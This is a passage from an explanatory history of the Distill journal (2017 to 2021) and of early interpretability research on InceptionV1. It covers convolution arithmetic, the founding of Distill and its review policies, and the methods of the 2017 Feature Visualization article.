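# Distill, the OpenAI Clarity team and the Circuits thread, 2017 to 2021

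## Background: what is inside an image-recognition network

Distill is an online, peer-reviewed journal of machine learning that opened in March 2017 and has been on hiatus since July 2021. In that period, a small group of researchers, first at Google Brain (one of Google's AI research groups) and later at the company OpenAI, used it to publish studies of neural networks that classify photographs. They tried to work out what individual neurons respond to and how their connections to other neurons produce those responses. Chris Olah led much of this work, which is part of a wider field called interpretability. Its best-known product is the Circuits thread, a series of short articles published from March 2020 to April 2021, most of them by Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI. Understanding the work requires some knowledge of how such networks compute, nearly all of which is arithmetic.

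### From pixels to layers

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers to produce a list of probabilities, one per category. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard layer, which convolves its input with a set of learned filters, sets every negative result to zero and, in some layers, shrinks the result by pooling.

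A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The computer lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum with the same weights. That sliding is the convolution. Take a grey image in which 0 is black and 1 is white, a bias of −0.5, and this filter:

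```
−1   0   +1
−1   0   +1
−1   0   +1
```

Suppose the left and middle columns of a patch are dark (0.1) and the right column is bright (0.9). Each row contributes −0.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the three rows add up to 2.4, and the bias of −0.5 brings the total to 1.9. On an evenly bright patch, the products cancel and only the −0.5 remains. On a patch that runs from bright to dark, the total is −2.4 − 0.5 = −2.9. The next step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces any number x with max(x, 0), so 1.9 stays the same and the other two totals become 0. Together, the filter, bias and ReLU respond to a vertical edge that is dark on the left but not to one that is dark on the right. To detect both kinds of edge, a network needs a second filter with the signs reversed.

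When the same filter slides across an image six columns wide, three dark and then three bright, its four possible positions give 0, 1.9, 1.9 and 0. Each number is an activation, and the activations from all positions form a new grid, called a channel, that roughly maps where the edges are. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" for the detector at a single position, while the Circuits articles usually use it for one set of weights applied at every position, which makes a neuron the same as a channel.

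The network learns these filters in training rather than having them written by hand. The weights start out random. A training program compares the network's output for a picture with the correct label, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with a very large number of pictures. Edge filters much like the one above reliably appear in the first layer.

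The second layer takes the first layer's channels as its input. If there are 64 channels, a 3×3 filter in the second layer has 3×3×64 = 576 weights, with a 3×3 grid for each channel. Activity in a channel at a given relative position raises the new neuron's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A corner detector could have positive weights for a horizontal edge in one place and a vertical edge next to it. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, makes the grid coarser in later layers, so neurons there draw on larger parts of the picture. The last layer produces one score per category, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

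First-layer weights have three input channels, which match red, green and blue, so anyone can display them as a small colour picture. A filter with 64 input channels cannot be displayed this way. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one of the reasons researchers rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer.

### InceptionV1

Most of the work in Distill concerns one network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it, mostly at Google, for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They called it GoogLeNet after LeNet, an early convolutional network. The design was codenamed Inception, and people began calling the original network InceptionV1 once it had successors. The competition supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Some categories are very similar,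 such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, and about a hundred are kinds of dog. These categories are much of the reason so many neurons in the later articles respond to snouts, floppy ears and fur.

GoogLeNet won the classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among its five best guesses. This result combined the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each picture. A single network using one crop per picture, which is closer to what the interpretability researchers studied, had a top-5 error of 10.07%.

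The layer names in the table are those of the Circuits articles; the sizes come from Szegedy and colleagues.

| Layers | Grid of positions | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1, conv2d2 | 56×56 | 64, 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28×28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14×14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7×7 | 832, 1,024 |

A label such as 3b:379 means neuron 379 in mixed3b. Distill's introduction to the Circuits thread puts the network's total at around 10,000 neurons. The layers in the table add up to 5,808, or 8,280 with the intermediate channels inside the "mixed" layers and the 1,000 class outputs, so the total depends somewhat on what one counts.

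The "mixed" layers have parallel branches. In mixed3b, 128 neurons have 1×1 filters, which combine the incoming channels at a single position; 192 have 3×3 filters; 96 have 5×5 filters; and 64 follow a pooling step. The layer outputs all 480 channels side by side. The designers wanted the network to handle detail at several scales at once, but they had limited computing power. The 5×5 filters would need 614,400 weights if they took all 256 incoming channels directly, so that branch first uses 1×1 filters to reduce the 256 channels to 32, which cuts the number of weights to about 85,000. This makes interpretation harder because it adds a compressed step between one layer's neurons and the next.

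This network became the standard one to study partly because the people who started the work were at Google and already had it to hand. It also has only 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. The third reason is that its neurons are readable. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and admitted that they did not know why. Because the network was chosen for its readable neurons, their readability is weaker evidence about networks in general. Later papers still studied it with newer tools, including *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) and Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025).

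### Activation space and directions

At each position in mixed3b, the network computes 480 activations. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 480-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. *Feature Visualization* calls the set of all possible combinations of activations "activation space".

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a direction gives weight 0.6 to a neuron that responds to wheels and weight 0.8 to one that responds to car windows. If their activations are 2 and 3, the activation along that direction is 0.6×2 + 0.8×3 = 3.6. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

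Nothing in the definition of a network guarantees that individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether they are in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the held-out images that most activated a chosen neuron, checked whether those images had something in common, and then did the same for random directions. On handwritten digits and on AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the random directions gave groups of images that looked just as coherent. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the few that produced the strongest activations. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often look meaningful, but less often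 than neurons do. Whether single neurons mean anything remained in dispute well into the period of the Circuits thread.

### Attribution and feature visualization

By 2017, researchers had settled on two approaches to studying the insides of vision networks. Attribution estimates how much each part of a given image, or each internal neuron, contributed to a given output. Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a given neuron or direction.

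In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented methods for both feature visualization and attribution. For feature visualization, they generated images that maximized the score of a class. For attribution, they computed a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the class score. For very small changes to a given image, the score behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, where each pixel's weight is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The size of the derivative can therefore be used to rank the pixel's importance. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives.

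Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest with an error of 46.4%, though their network had learned only from labels, not object positions. The winner, which was trained on positions, reached 29.9%. The maps were based on derivatives, though, and a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which isn't quite the same as what caused the answer. Zeiler and Fergus instead slid a grey square over the picture to see when the probability of the right answer fell. Covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". In another picture, the strongest late-layer channel responded to lettering on a car, while the classification depended most on a wheel. So knowing what excites a neuron isn't enough to tell whether it mattered for a given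 answer. Five years later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* still found no clearly right method of attribution.

### Before 2017

Feature visualization has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe the work on artificial networks as the same search for a preferred stimulus. With an artificial network, however, researchers can calculate the stimulus.

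Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization, which starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern, which they took as a sign that one picture characterizes a neuron well. That inference now looks weaker because, according to Nguyen and colleagues, runs on larger networks also tend to converge on similar pictures, even though a single neuron in those networks can respond to several different things. One responded to the faces of both humans and lions.

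In their 2009 paper, Erhan and colleagues also tested a method from Lee and colleagues that used the network's weights. It describes a second-layer neuron by adding up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it. Erhan and colleagues noted that the method leaves out the many weaker connections and skips the non-linear step between the layers. Both objections also apply, to some degree, to the circuit diagrams of 2020.

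A 2013 result made the calculated pictures harder to trust. In the same paper as the random directions, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried. After changes too slight to notice, AlexNet labelled correctly classified pictures "ostrich". The researchers named such pictures adversarial examples. Some also fooled networks they had not been made for. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled another, with layers of a different size, 20.3% of the time, and digits altered to fool the second fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither network.

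Feature visualization uses nearly the same procedure. Adjusting pixels only to raise a neuron's activation usually produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. To get a readable picture from an ImageNet network, researchers had to steer the optimization towards natural-looking images.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a simple constraint of this kind in *Inceptionism*, a post of 18 June on Google's research blog. They started from noise, required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, and produced recognizable images of bananas. Their images of dumbbells also included a muscular arm. They guessed that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without one, and gave this as an example of a training fault that visualization can reveal.

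They also fed in ordinary photographs without choosing a category. They picked a layer, altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detected in it, and repeated the step on the result. A cloud that slightly resembled a bird became more like a bird with each repetition. Early layers produced strokes and ornament, and later layers produced whole animals because the network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code as *DeepDream* on 1 July, and the pictures, which became popular as art, came to be known by the same name.

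DeepDream is poor evidence about what any single neuron does, because it excites a whole layer at once. But it brought together some of the people and much of the code for later work. Alexander Mordvintsev was then a software engineer at Google, and Olah was an intern. Two years later, every experiment in *Feature Visualization* ran on code that Mordvintsev had written. In *Zoom In*, the opening article of the Circuits thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that all their work on InceptionV1 owed a debt to Mordvintsev's early explorations.

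## The founding of Distill and its first rules, 2016 to 2018

On 20 March 2017, Chris Olah announced that he would stop writing about deep learning on his personal blog. People had read its articles more than two million times, and universities used some of them in courses. But the work often felt illegitimate to him, Olah wrote in the announcement on *colah's blog* (2017). He was best at explaining other people's discoveries, and he found it hard not to see that as less important than making them. He also wanted to write with other people, but the owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit. He would now publish in Distill, which he and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google Brain, launched the same day.

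### Research debt

Two days later the journal published the argument behind it, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which compares a mature field to a mountain. Newcomers climb it by mastering earlier work, and those who reach the top add new stones, which lengthens the climb for everyone after them. Researchers tend to treat the climb as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter thought much of it was avoidable and called the burden research debt, after "technical debt", programmers' name for the trouble that hasty code causes later. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah gave as examples poor expositions, important ideas that nobody has properly worked out, and notation that makes a subject needlessly hard. He also recalled an essay by the mathematician Thurston about what happens when someone takes all the accessible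 results in a field without explaining them. Newcomers get no credit for redoing the work and can't understand it well enough to build on it.

Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose that N researchers want to understand one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, a total of a + b(N−1). Olah and Carter give no figures, but invented ones show the effect of group size. If explaining takes 10 hours and understanding takes 2, each member of a group of 10 spends 28 hours, and each member of a group of 100 spends 208. If everyone instead spends 30 hours explaining, and that halves the reading time to 1 hour, the totals become 39 and 129. The extra explaining adds 11 hours per person in the small group but saves 79 in the large one. Researchers specialise when there is too much to read, so on this argument bad explanations limit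 how large a field can grow before it splits into specialties.

The total time saved depends heavily on the number of readers. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000, so saving each of them one second saved about 28 hours. Few research papers have that many readers. With the numbers above, 20 extra hours of explaining would take more time than they saved on a paper with a dozen readers. The author also does all the extra work, though the benefit goes to the readers.

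Olah and Carter also argued that explaining an idea well often means changing it, by finding a better notation, abstraction or picture, and that this can take as much insight as the original discovery. They wanted "research distiller" to be a recognised role alongside theoretician and experimentalist. In their view, plenty of people wanted to do this work but lacked a career path, training and role models, because colleagues did not count explanation as a research contribution. They wrote that some researchers might also prefer their work to look difficult, but they thought this was a minor cause of the shortage of distillers.

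### The launch, the backers and the prize

The founders tried to make explanations count by publishing them in a real journal, so that people who made interactive articles and visualizations would have a publication that universities and employers recognised. Distill's editors (2021) described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing, though by then they had stopped believing in this theory. On its home page, Distill criticised "proxy papers", conventional papers that researchers write about unconventional work so that it will earn credit. PDFs also cannot hold interactive diagrams.

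Olah had himself benefited from recognition. He had left university without a degree, and in 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects. He told 80,000 Hours that the validation was probably worth more than the money, because the adults in his life accepted his plans once he had the fellowship.

The editors therefore took care over the formalities of academic publishing. Nielsen (2017), a writer and adviser to Distill, noted in his launch post in *Distill* that the journal had an ISSN, the serial number libraries use for periodicals, and belonged to CrossRef, which registers permanent identifiers for articles. Google Scholar would also index its articles. Beyond academic credit, Nielsen wanted articles that let people change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once. He thought "readers" was no longer an adequate word for these people.

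Carter and Olah announced the journal on Google's research blog (*Distill*, 2017). They described it as an independent organization and a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the non-profit research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The steering committee included Nielsen from YC Research and Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI, whose role was announced the same day (Brockman and Karpathy, *Distill*, 2017). Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind also joined (Mohamed and King, *Distill*, 2017). Packt Hub's *Momentum works* lists two members from outside machine learning: Mike Bostock, who created the visualization library d3.js, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*.

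Distill had been publishing informally for six months before the launch. Its first articles came out in September 2016, and because the journal matches issue numbers to months, it lists its first issue as volume 1, issue 9 in its *Information for Archivists & Librarians*. The early articles explained existing techniques, such as t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page, and attention in neural networks.

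The founders also set up a Distill Prize for clear work on machine learning. According to the prize's terms, each award would be about $10,000, from an initial endowment of $125,000. The donors were DeepMind, the Open Philanthropy Project, Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. Olah and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also administered the prize, each gave $25,000. The prize was legally separate from the journal and open to work from any venue.

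Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* lists the grant under risks from advanced AI. Staff hoped to encourage a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems and to meet researchers who wrote clearly about them. They said better interpretability was another possible benefit but had not been a major reason for the grant. They estimated a 60% chance that the prize would have gone ahead just as well without their money.

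### How an article was made

Distill borrowed its production methods from software engineering. Authors wrote their articles as web pages using the journal's template, which supplied the layout and the usual academic features. Distill also provided an example article to copy. The files were kept in a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and a record of every change. Distill's system turned each draft into a working page at a password-protected address, so the author could show it to colleagues.

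Reviewers commented in the repository's issue tracker, where programmers normally report bugs, and the author replied there. When Distill accepted an article, it made the whole repository public, including the reviews. Readers could then see how the text had changed, report mistakes or submit corrections. If Distill rejected an article, the author decided whether anyone else could see the reviews. The earliest articles received only an informal review because Distill did not yet have a written policy.

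Distill told prospective authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours, and that a team usually needed at least one person who was very keen on explaining things. Most researchers lacked the design skills needed, so Distill's volunteer editors helped them with diagrams, structure and prose.

Some later articles also linked to notebooks, pages of code that a reader can run in a web browser without installing anything. A notebook could reproduce a diagram from the article, and the reader could then change the code and try something new. The editors called this "active reproducibility", meaning that repeating the work should be convenient, not just possible.

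### A diagram that corrected its author

The editors' favourite example was an article by Gabriel Goh from April 2017. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, explains a common addition to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. With *w* for the weights and *f* for the error, one step of gradient descent is:

w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here ∇f(w) is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the error with respect to each weight, and α sets the step size. Momentum adds a decaying memory of past gradients, z, and steps along that instead:

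z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory fades. At β = 0 the method is plain gradient descent again.

The usual explanation compares momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill. Goh accepted the comparison but thought it left too much out, so he analysed momentum on a simple error surface shaped like a smooth bowl, steeper in some directions than in others. The remaining distance to the minimum splits into separate components, one for each main direction of the bowl. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how sharply the bowl curves that way. Gradient descent with step size α multiplies each component by 1 − αλ at every step. A step size small enough to avoid diverging in the steep directions makes slow progress in the shallow ones.

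In Goh's diagrams, readers move sliders for α and β and watch the components shrink. One version has three directions, with eigenvalues 0.01, 0.1 and 1. His formulas give the best settings for this case as α ≈ 1.98 for gradient descent, and α ≈ 3.31 with β ≈ 0.67 for momentum. The table shows the long-run factor by which each component shrinks per step at these settings, ignoring signs.

| Eigenvalue λ | Gradient descent | Momentum |
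|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.818 |

An error multiplied by 0.980 at each step takes about 230 steps to fall to a hundredth of its size, compared with about 23 steps at 0.818. Goh warned that these settings are best in the long run, but not necessarily over the first few steps.

In the August 2018 editorial *Distill Update 2018*, the editors wrote that building an interactive diagram had shown Goh that momentum flattened the spectrum of eigenvalues in ways he had not expected. The right-hand column shows one way this can happen. The curvature differs a hundredfold between the first and last directions, but with momentum all three components shrink at the same rate.

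This fits the claim in *Research Debt* that explaining is a way of thinking, but it is a single case and comes from editors who had a journal to promote. A static plot of the same formulas might have taught Goh the same thing. But an interactive diagram makes it easy to try settings that nobody had thought to plot, which is probably its advantage.

### Google's house journal?

In June 2018, the publishing executive Kent Anderson asked who was behind Distill in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018), a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he had founded. Anderson counted ten articles: four from 2016, five from 2017 and one so far from 2018. Of 26 authors, 21 worked for Google, and 12 had been editors of the journal. Google owned the web domain, and Anderson could find no sign that Distill existed as a separate legal entity. He had written to the editors and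 an adviser, but nobody had replied. He found the use of GitHub for reviews intriguing, but was tempted to write Distill off as a "corporate vanity journal". He advised the editors to separate it from Google and add an editorial board and proper management.

The 12 editors in Anderson's count are only three people: Olah with six articles, Carter with five, and Arvind Satyanarayan with one, which came out before he became an editor. Anderson seems to have counted an author again for each article, so it isn't true that nearly half of the people who wrote for Distill also ran it. But Olah had co-written six of the ten articles, which is arguably worse for a journal that called itself independent.

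Any clear work on machine learning was eligible for the prize, wherever it had appeared. Anderson mistakenly believed that it went to the best Distill papers, and asked how that could work when so many authors were editors. He was right that the organisers still had not announced a winner months after the date they had set. He also suggested, on circumstantial evidence, that Google was avoiding the legal duties of a publisher by not claiming the journal as its own.

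Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied on his site that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishing was what needed to adapt. He described The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishers. He may be right, but a good readership doesn't show whether a journal is independent.

### The August 2018 update

The editors published their editorial two months after Anderson's post and did not mention it. Anderson had noted that a draft form for reviewers had been online for three weeks, so they had begun revising the review process before he wrote. But the editorial dealt with some of the same problems and gave the first figures on how the journal was doing.

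Distill had published 12 papers and reached more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in *Journal Citation Reports*, a standard index. The editors admitted that the comparison was not quite fair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential papers. One or two highly cited papers can also greatly raise an average over only 12.

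More than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed an article that linked to one. That implies roughly 200,000 readers for those articles. The editors did not report how many of the 6,000, if any, went on to run new experiments. Almost all the other readers only read the articles and played with the diagrams, so Nielsen's hope of turning readers into users was still far from being met.

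The prize had attracted 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long, and the organisers had no good way to judge them. They also blamed the delay on their own perfectionism, and now hoped to choose winners by Thanksgiving.

The heaviest burden was mentoring, which could take an editor 20 to 80 hours per article on top of a normal research job. It was also awkward for editors to coach an author for weeks and then decide whether to reject the article. Some authors waited a long time for a decision.

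The editors therefore ended the mentoring policy. Under the new rules, Distill considered only complete articles and judged them as they stood. An editor first took about one to four weeks to decide whether a submission suited the journal. Outside reviewers then spent one to three months assessing whether it advanced the field's discussion, communicated outstandingly well and was honest about its weaknesses. After publication, readers could raise objections, and Distill might display a serious one in the margin if the author did not deal with it. Ending the mentoring made sense for overworked volunteers, but it probably favoured teams that already had someone who could design and program diagrams, as Olah and Carter's did.

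On conflicts of interest, the editors wrote that people in such a small community often knew one another. They had been asking members of the steering committee, usually Ian Goodfellow, to help find independent editors when conflicts arose. The new rules barred editors from handling their own papers, or any paper on which they could not be objective. A temporary "acting editor" from outside the journal, at arm's length from the authors, would take over, and Distill would publish the acting editor's name with the article. This addressed the worry that editors might approve their own work, but not the complaint about how much of the journal they wrote, which returned in later years. The editors planned to recruit more colleagues and announced Satyanarayan's appointment as a first step. They were also willing to expand slowly into other sciences, partly because so few people worked on both machine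 learning and this kind of writing.

Distill's editors also required an article to differ substantially from anything its authors had formally published, and they were wary of work the authors had released informally. They did not want people to think of a Distill article as the blog post that accompanies the real paper. The rule followed from the journal's founding theory, but it made publishing there riskier, because authors could not also submit much the same work to a conference. Their credit depended on how seriously employers and other researchers took Distill.

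The editors also worried that their high standards might lead researchers to hold back early results until they had a polished article, which could be bad for the field. They made no new rule to address this, but they hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics, the form the Circuits thread took two years later.

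## Feature visualization, 2017

On 7 November 2017, eight months after its launch, Distill published *Feature Visualization*, which describes the method used to make most of the pictures of neurons in the journal's later articles. Researchers had been generating such pictures since 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert sorted the existing techniques, added some of their own and published a picture of every channel in GoogLeNet as an appendix. Olah was an editor of the journal, so Ian Goodfellow handled the review, with three anonymous reviewers.

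### The basic algorithm

Training keeps the pictures fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights of a trained network fixed and changes the picture. A researcher first chooses an objective, some number f(x) that the network computes from the picture x. Starting from random noise, the program then repeats the gradient descent step hundreds or thousands of times, with pixels in place of weights and the sign reversed so that f rises:

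x ← x + α∇f(x)

The choice of objective determines what the picture shows.

| Objective | What the program maximizes |
|---|---|
| Neuron | one channel's activation at a single position |
| Channel | one channel's activations at all positions |
| Layer | the squares of all activations in a layer, as in DeepDream |
| Class logit | a category's score before softmax |
| Class probability | a category's probability after softmax |

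Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. For whole categories, optimizing the logit, which is the category's score before softmax turns scores into probabilities, gave better pictures than optimizing the probability. The usual explanation is that the optimization can raise a category's probability just by lowering the scores of its rivals. If there are two categories and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the rival's score to −2 raises the first category's probability to 98% without adding anything of that category to the picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought softmax might also make the optimization harder.

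Searching the dataset for the photographs that activate a neuron most is easier than optimizing an image, but it can leave unclear what the neuron responds to, because things occur together in photographs. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, it might respond to ears, fur or the grass. "Feature Visualization" argued that optimization separates the causes of a neuron's behaviour from things that merely accompany them, since optimization should add grass only if grass raises the activation. Much of the later dispute about the method concerns this claim.

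### Where the noise comes from

In this simple form, the algorithm produces mostly high-frequency noise, which seems closely related to adversarial examples. If it runs for long enough, some of what the neuron detects in photographs also appears, but the noise still dominates.

The authors did not fully understand the cause, but part of it is how the layers sample the picture. Some filters move two pixels at a time instead of one. Along a single row, a filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 under one. When the program computes the gradient, every other pixel therefore receives contributions from twice as many filter positions. In two dimensions this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, whatever the neuron detects. Pooling has a similar effect.

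By 2017 researchers had tried many ways of suppressing the noise. One was to reduce high frequencies, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the picture at each step. Edges are also high-frequency, so these methods weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture but largely spares its edges, works slightly better.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture a little before each step. Noise that depends on how individual pixels line up with the filters loses its effect after a small shift, but an eye is still recognizable. Over many steps, the patterns that survive the transformations build up.

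Learned priors are the strongest constraint. A researcher trains a second model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), on real photographs so that it learns to produce realistic pictures, and then searches only among the pictures it can make. The results look the most like photographs. But if a face appears, it is hard to know whether it came from the network under study or from the generator's tendency to produce faces.

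### Preconditioning

The article's main technical contribution was to change the coordinates in which the program performs gradient ascent, an optimization technique called preconditioning. A two-pixel image is enough to show how it works.

Suppose that across many photographs the brightness of each pixel has variance 1, and that the correlation between the two is 0.9. Their covariance matrix is:

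```
C =  1.0   0.9
     0.9   1.0
```

Any change to this picture is a mixture of a shared change (1, 1), which brightens both pixels, and a difference (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other. Multiplying by C turns (1, 1) into (1.9, 1.9) and (1, −1) into (0.1, −0.1), so the variance of the photographs is 19 times as large in the shared direction as in the other.

The picture can be written as x = Az, where A is a matrix with AAᵀ = C. The new coordinates z are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. If the pixel gradient is g, the chain rule gives Aᵀg as the gradient for z. A step of αAᵀg in z changes the picture by αAAᵀg, which is αCg. So climbing in the new coordinates multiplies the shared part of every step by 1.9 and the difference by 0.1.

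For example, a gradient of (1, 0) would ordinarily brighten only the left pixel. Preconditioning turns it into (1, 0.9), which brightens both almost equally. A checkerboard gradient of (1, −1) shrinks to (0.1, −0.1), so the program can still draw a sharp edge, but doing so takes about ten times as long. Preconditioning changes how quickly the program moves in each direction, and therefore which peak in the score it is likely to reach. It leaves the peaks where they were, whereas a frequency penalty changes which picture scores best.

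For two pixels, the shared change and the difference are the Fourier basis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. The same basis works for a full-sized picture because neighbouring pixels are correlated to about the same degree everywhere in it, so the waves are uncorrelated with one another. The program then only has to scale the waves to equal energy. Colours need a separate step because a pixel that is bright in red is usually bright in green and blue too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training photographs and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of finding a suitable matrix A.

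In practice they used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. This roughly evens out the steps in z, so in the two-pixel example the picture would move in proportion to the square roots, about 1.38 and 0.32. The preference for smooth changes would fall from 19:1 to about 4:1.

The authors were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up optimization or also leads to different images. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests it was only slow. But with every other regularizer turned off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise.

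Mordvintsev had already found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the pictures. Olah explained the trick as gradient descent in a different basis, and the two then used that explanation to try other ways of representing the image. This division of labour is relevant to what *Research Debt* had said about explanation.

### The published recipe

Unless the article notes otherwise, its pictures come from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis. At every step, the program transforms the picture as follows:

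1. It adds 16 pixels of padding to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. It shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels.
3. It scales the picture by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. It rotates the picture by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. It shifts the picture again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops off the padding.

The code for "Feature Visualization" was released as an open-source library, Lucid. The paper acknowledges that methods are difficult to compare fairly because each depends on its settings, and it judges the improvement by eye.

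### Diversity and neuron 4e:55

The optimization usually finds only one of the things a neuron responds to. To find the others, *Feature Visualization* generates several pictures at once and also optimizes them to differ from one another.

The measure of difference comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of another picture. For each generated picture, the program computes a Gram matrix G from the activations in one layer:

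G_ij = Σ over positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The entry G_ij is large when channels i and j are strongly active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving a pattern from one corner to another hardly changes the matrix, so the program can't earn a reward just by shifting things around. It then flattens each matrix into a list of numbers, vec(G), and compares every pair of pictures a and b:

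C_diversity = −Σ_a Σ_b≠a [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists have the same proportions. The minus sign makes similar pictures lower the total. The program maximizes this term together with the ordinary objective.

Neuron 143 in mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. The picture made without it contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and even included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Neuron 9 in mixed5a turned out to respond to several kinds of ball.

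Neuron 55 in mixed4e, or 4e:55, was harder to describe because its pictures showed both animals, such as cats and foxes, and the bodies of cars. "Feature Visualization" said that such examples suggest neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. Neurons of this kind, later called polysemantic neurons, became a serious problem for the Circuits thread.

If single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding a network, combinations of them might be better. "Feature Visualization" showed that adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. But it left largely open how to choose meaningful combinations, and whether especially meaningful ones existed.

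The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and does not necessarily divide things as a person would. For example, the ball pictures did not separate footballs neatly from golf balls. Methods that start from groups of real photographs split a neuron's responses more naturally. In later work on multimodal neurons, OpenAI steered the optimization towards a facet that the researcher had chosen.

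### Do the pictures help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first to measure whether people learn anything from pictures of hidden neurons. It tested the 2017 method on InceptionV1. In the first of two experiments, ten participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference pictures were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet.

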